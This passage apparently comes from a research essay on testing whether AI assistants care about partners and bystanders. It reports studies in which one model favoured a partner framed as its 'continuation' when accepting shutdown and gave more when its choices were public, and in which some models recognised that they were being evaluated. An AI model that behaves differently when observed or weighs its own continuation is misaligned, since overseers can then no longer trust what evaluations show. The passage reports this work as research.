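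- Change how close the partner seems without changing how useful it is. A change in behavior then suggests real concern, while no change proves nothing.
- Change how useful the partner is. If behavior stays the same, the agent probably wasn't helping for the return.

Perrault and Wilder ran these tests on three models in an imaginary world where agents earn credits, pay for their own upkeep and shut down if they run out. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown when this gave 10,000 credits to a partner described as its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called the partner a "fork". The prompt described both as exact copies of the model's situation up to that point, so the difference can't come from how useful the partner was. Sol also gave other models more when its choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every partner, whether or not its choices were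 public, with little difference between the two. GLM 5.3 showed some concern for all its partners but, like Sol, gave more in public.

These results suggest that an assistant that helps in order to get something back should treat bystanders worse than regular partners, because bystanders usually can't return a favor or damage its reputation. An assistant that cares about others should treat both alike. Perrault and Wilder wouldn't yet rely on such a prediction, because small differences in framing can greatly change how current models behave. Some models also recognized the test. GLM 5.3 referred to an evaluation or simulation in 19 percent of its ordinary responses, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4 percent.

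Even so, small experiments can answer questions that observing assistants in use can't. If a colleague misses a deadline after an assistant has taken the last meeting room, nobody can rerun the week with a more considerate assistant and everything else unchanged. Researchers can do this in a gridworld in seconds. Yadav and colleagues used the same control to separate asking for information from answering requests, and Melting Pot used it to give every method the same unfamiliar partners. Anthropic could measure the effect of a better model in Project Deal only because it ran the market four times, three of them without any goods changing hands.

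A small experiment can also refute a general claim. If an assistant leaves a person trapped in a corner in just one layout, that shows an assistant can serve its user well and still fail someone else. But finding no harm in many layouts wouldn't show that the assistant is safe in a hospital, where it may face a situation the designers never thought of.

To find out whether a ranking holds for real assistants, researchers have to repeat the same comparison in settings progressively closer to real use. Laidlaw and colleagues took one such step by replacing simulated builders with people. For the objectives tested in Disempower-Grid, the equivalent would be to have people play the bystander, first with a fixed assistant and then over several days, so that they have time to change their route, complain or give up.
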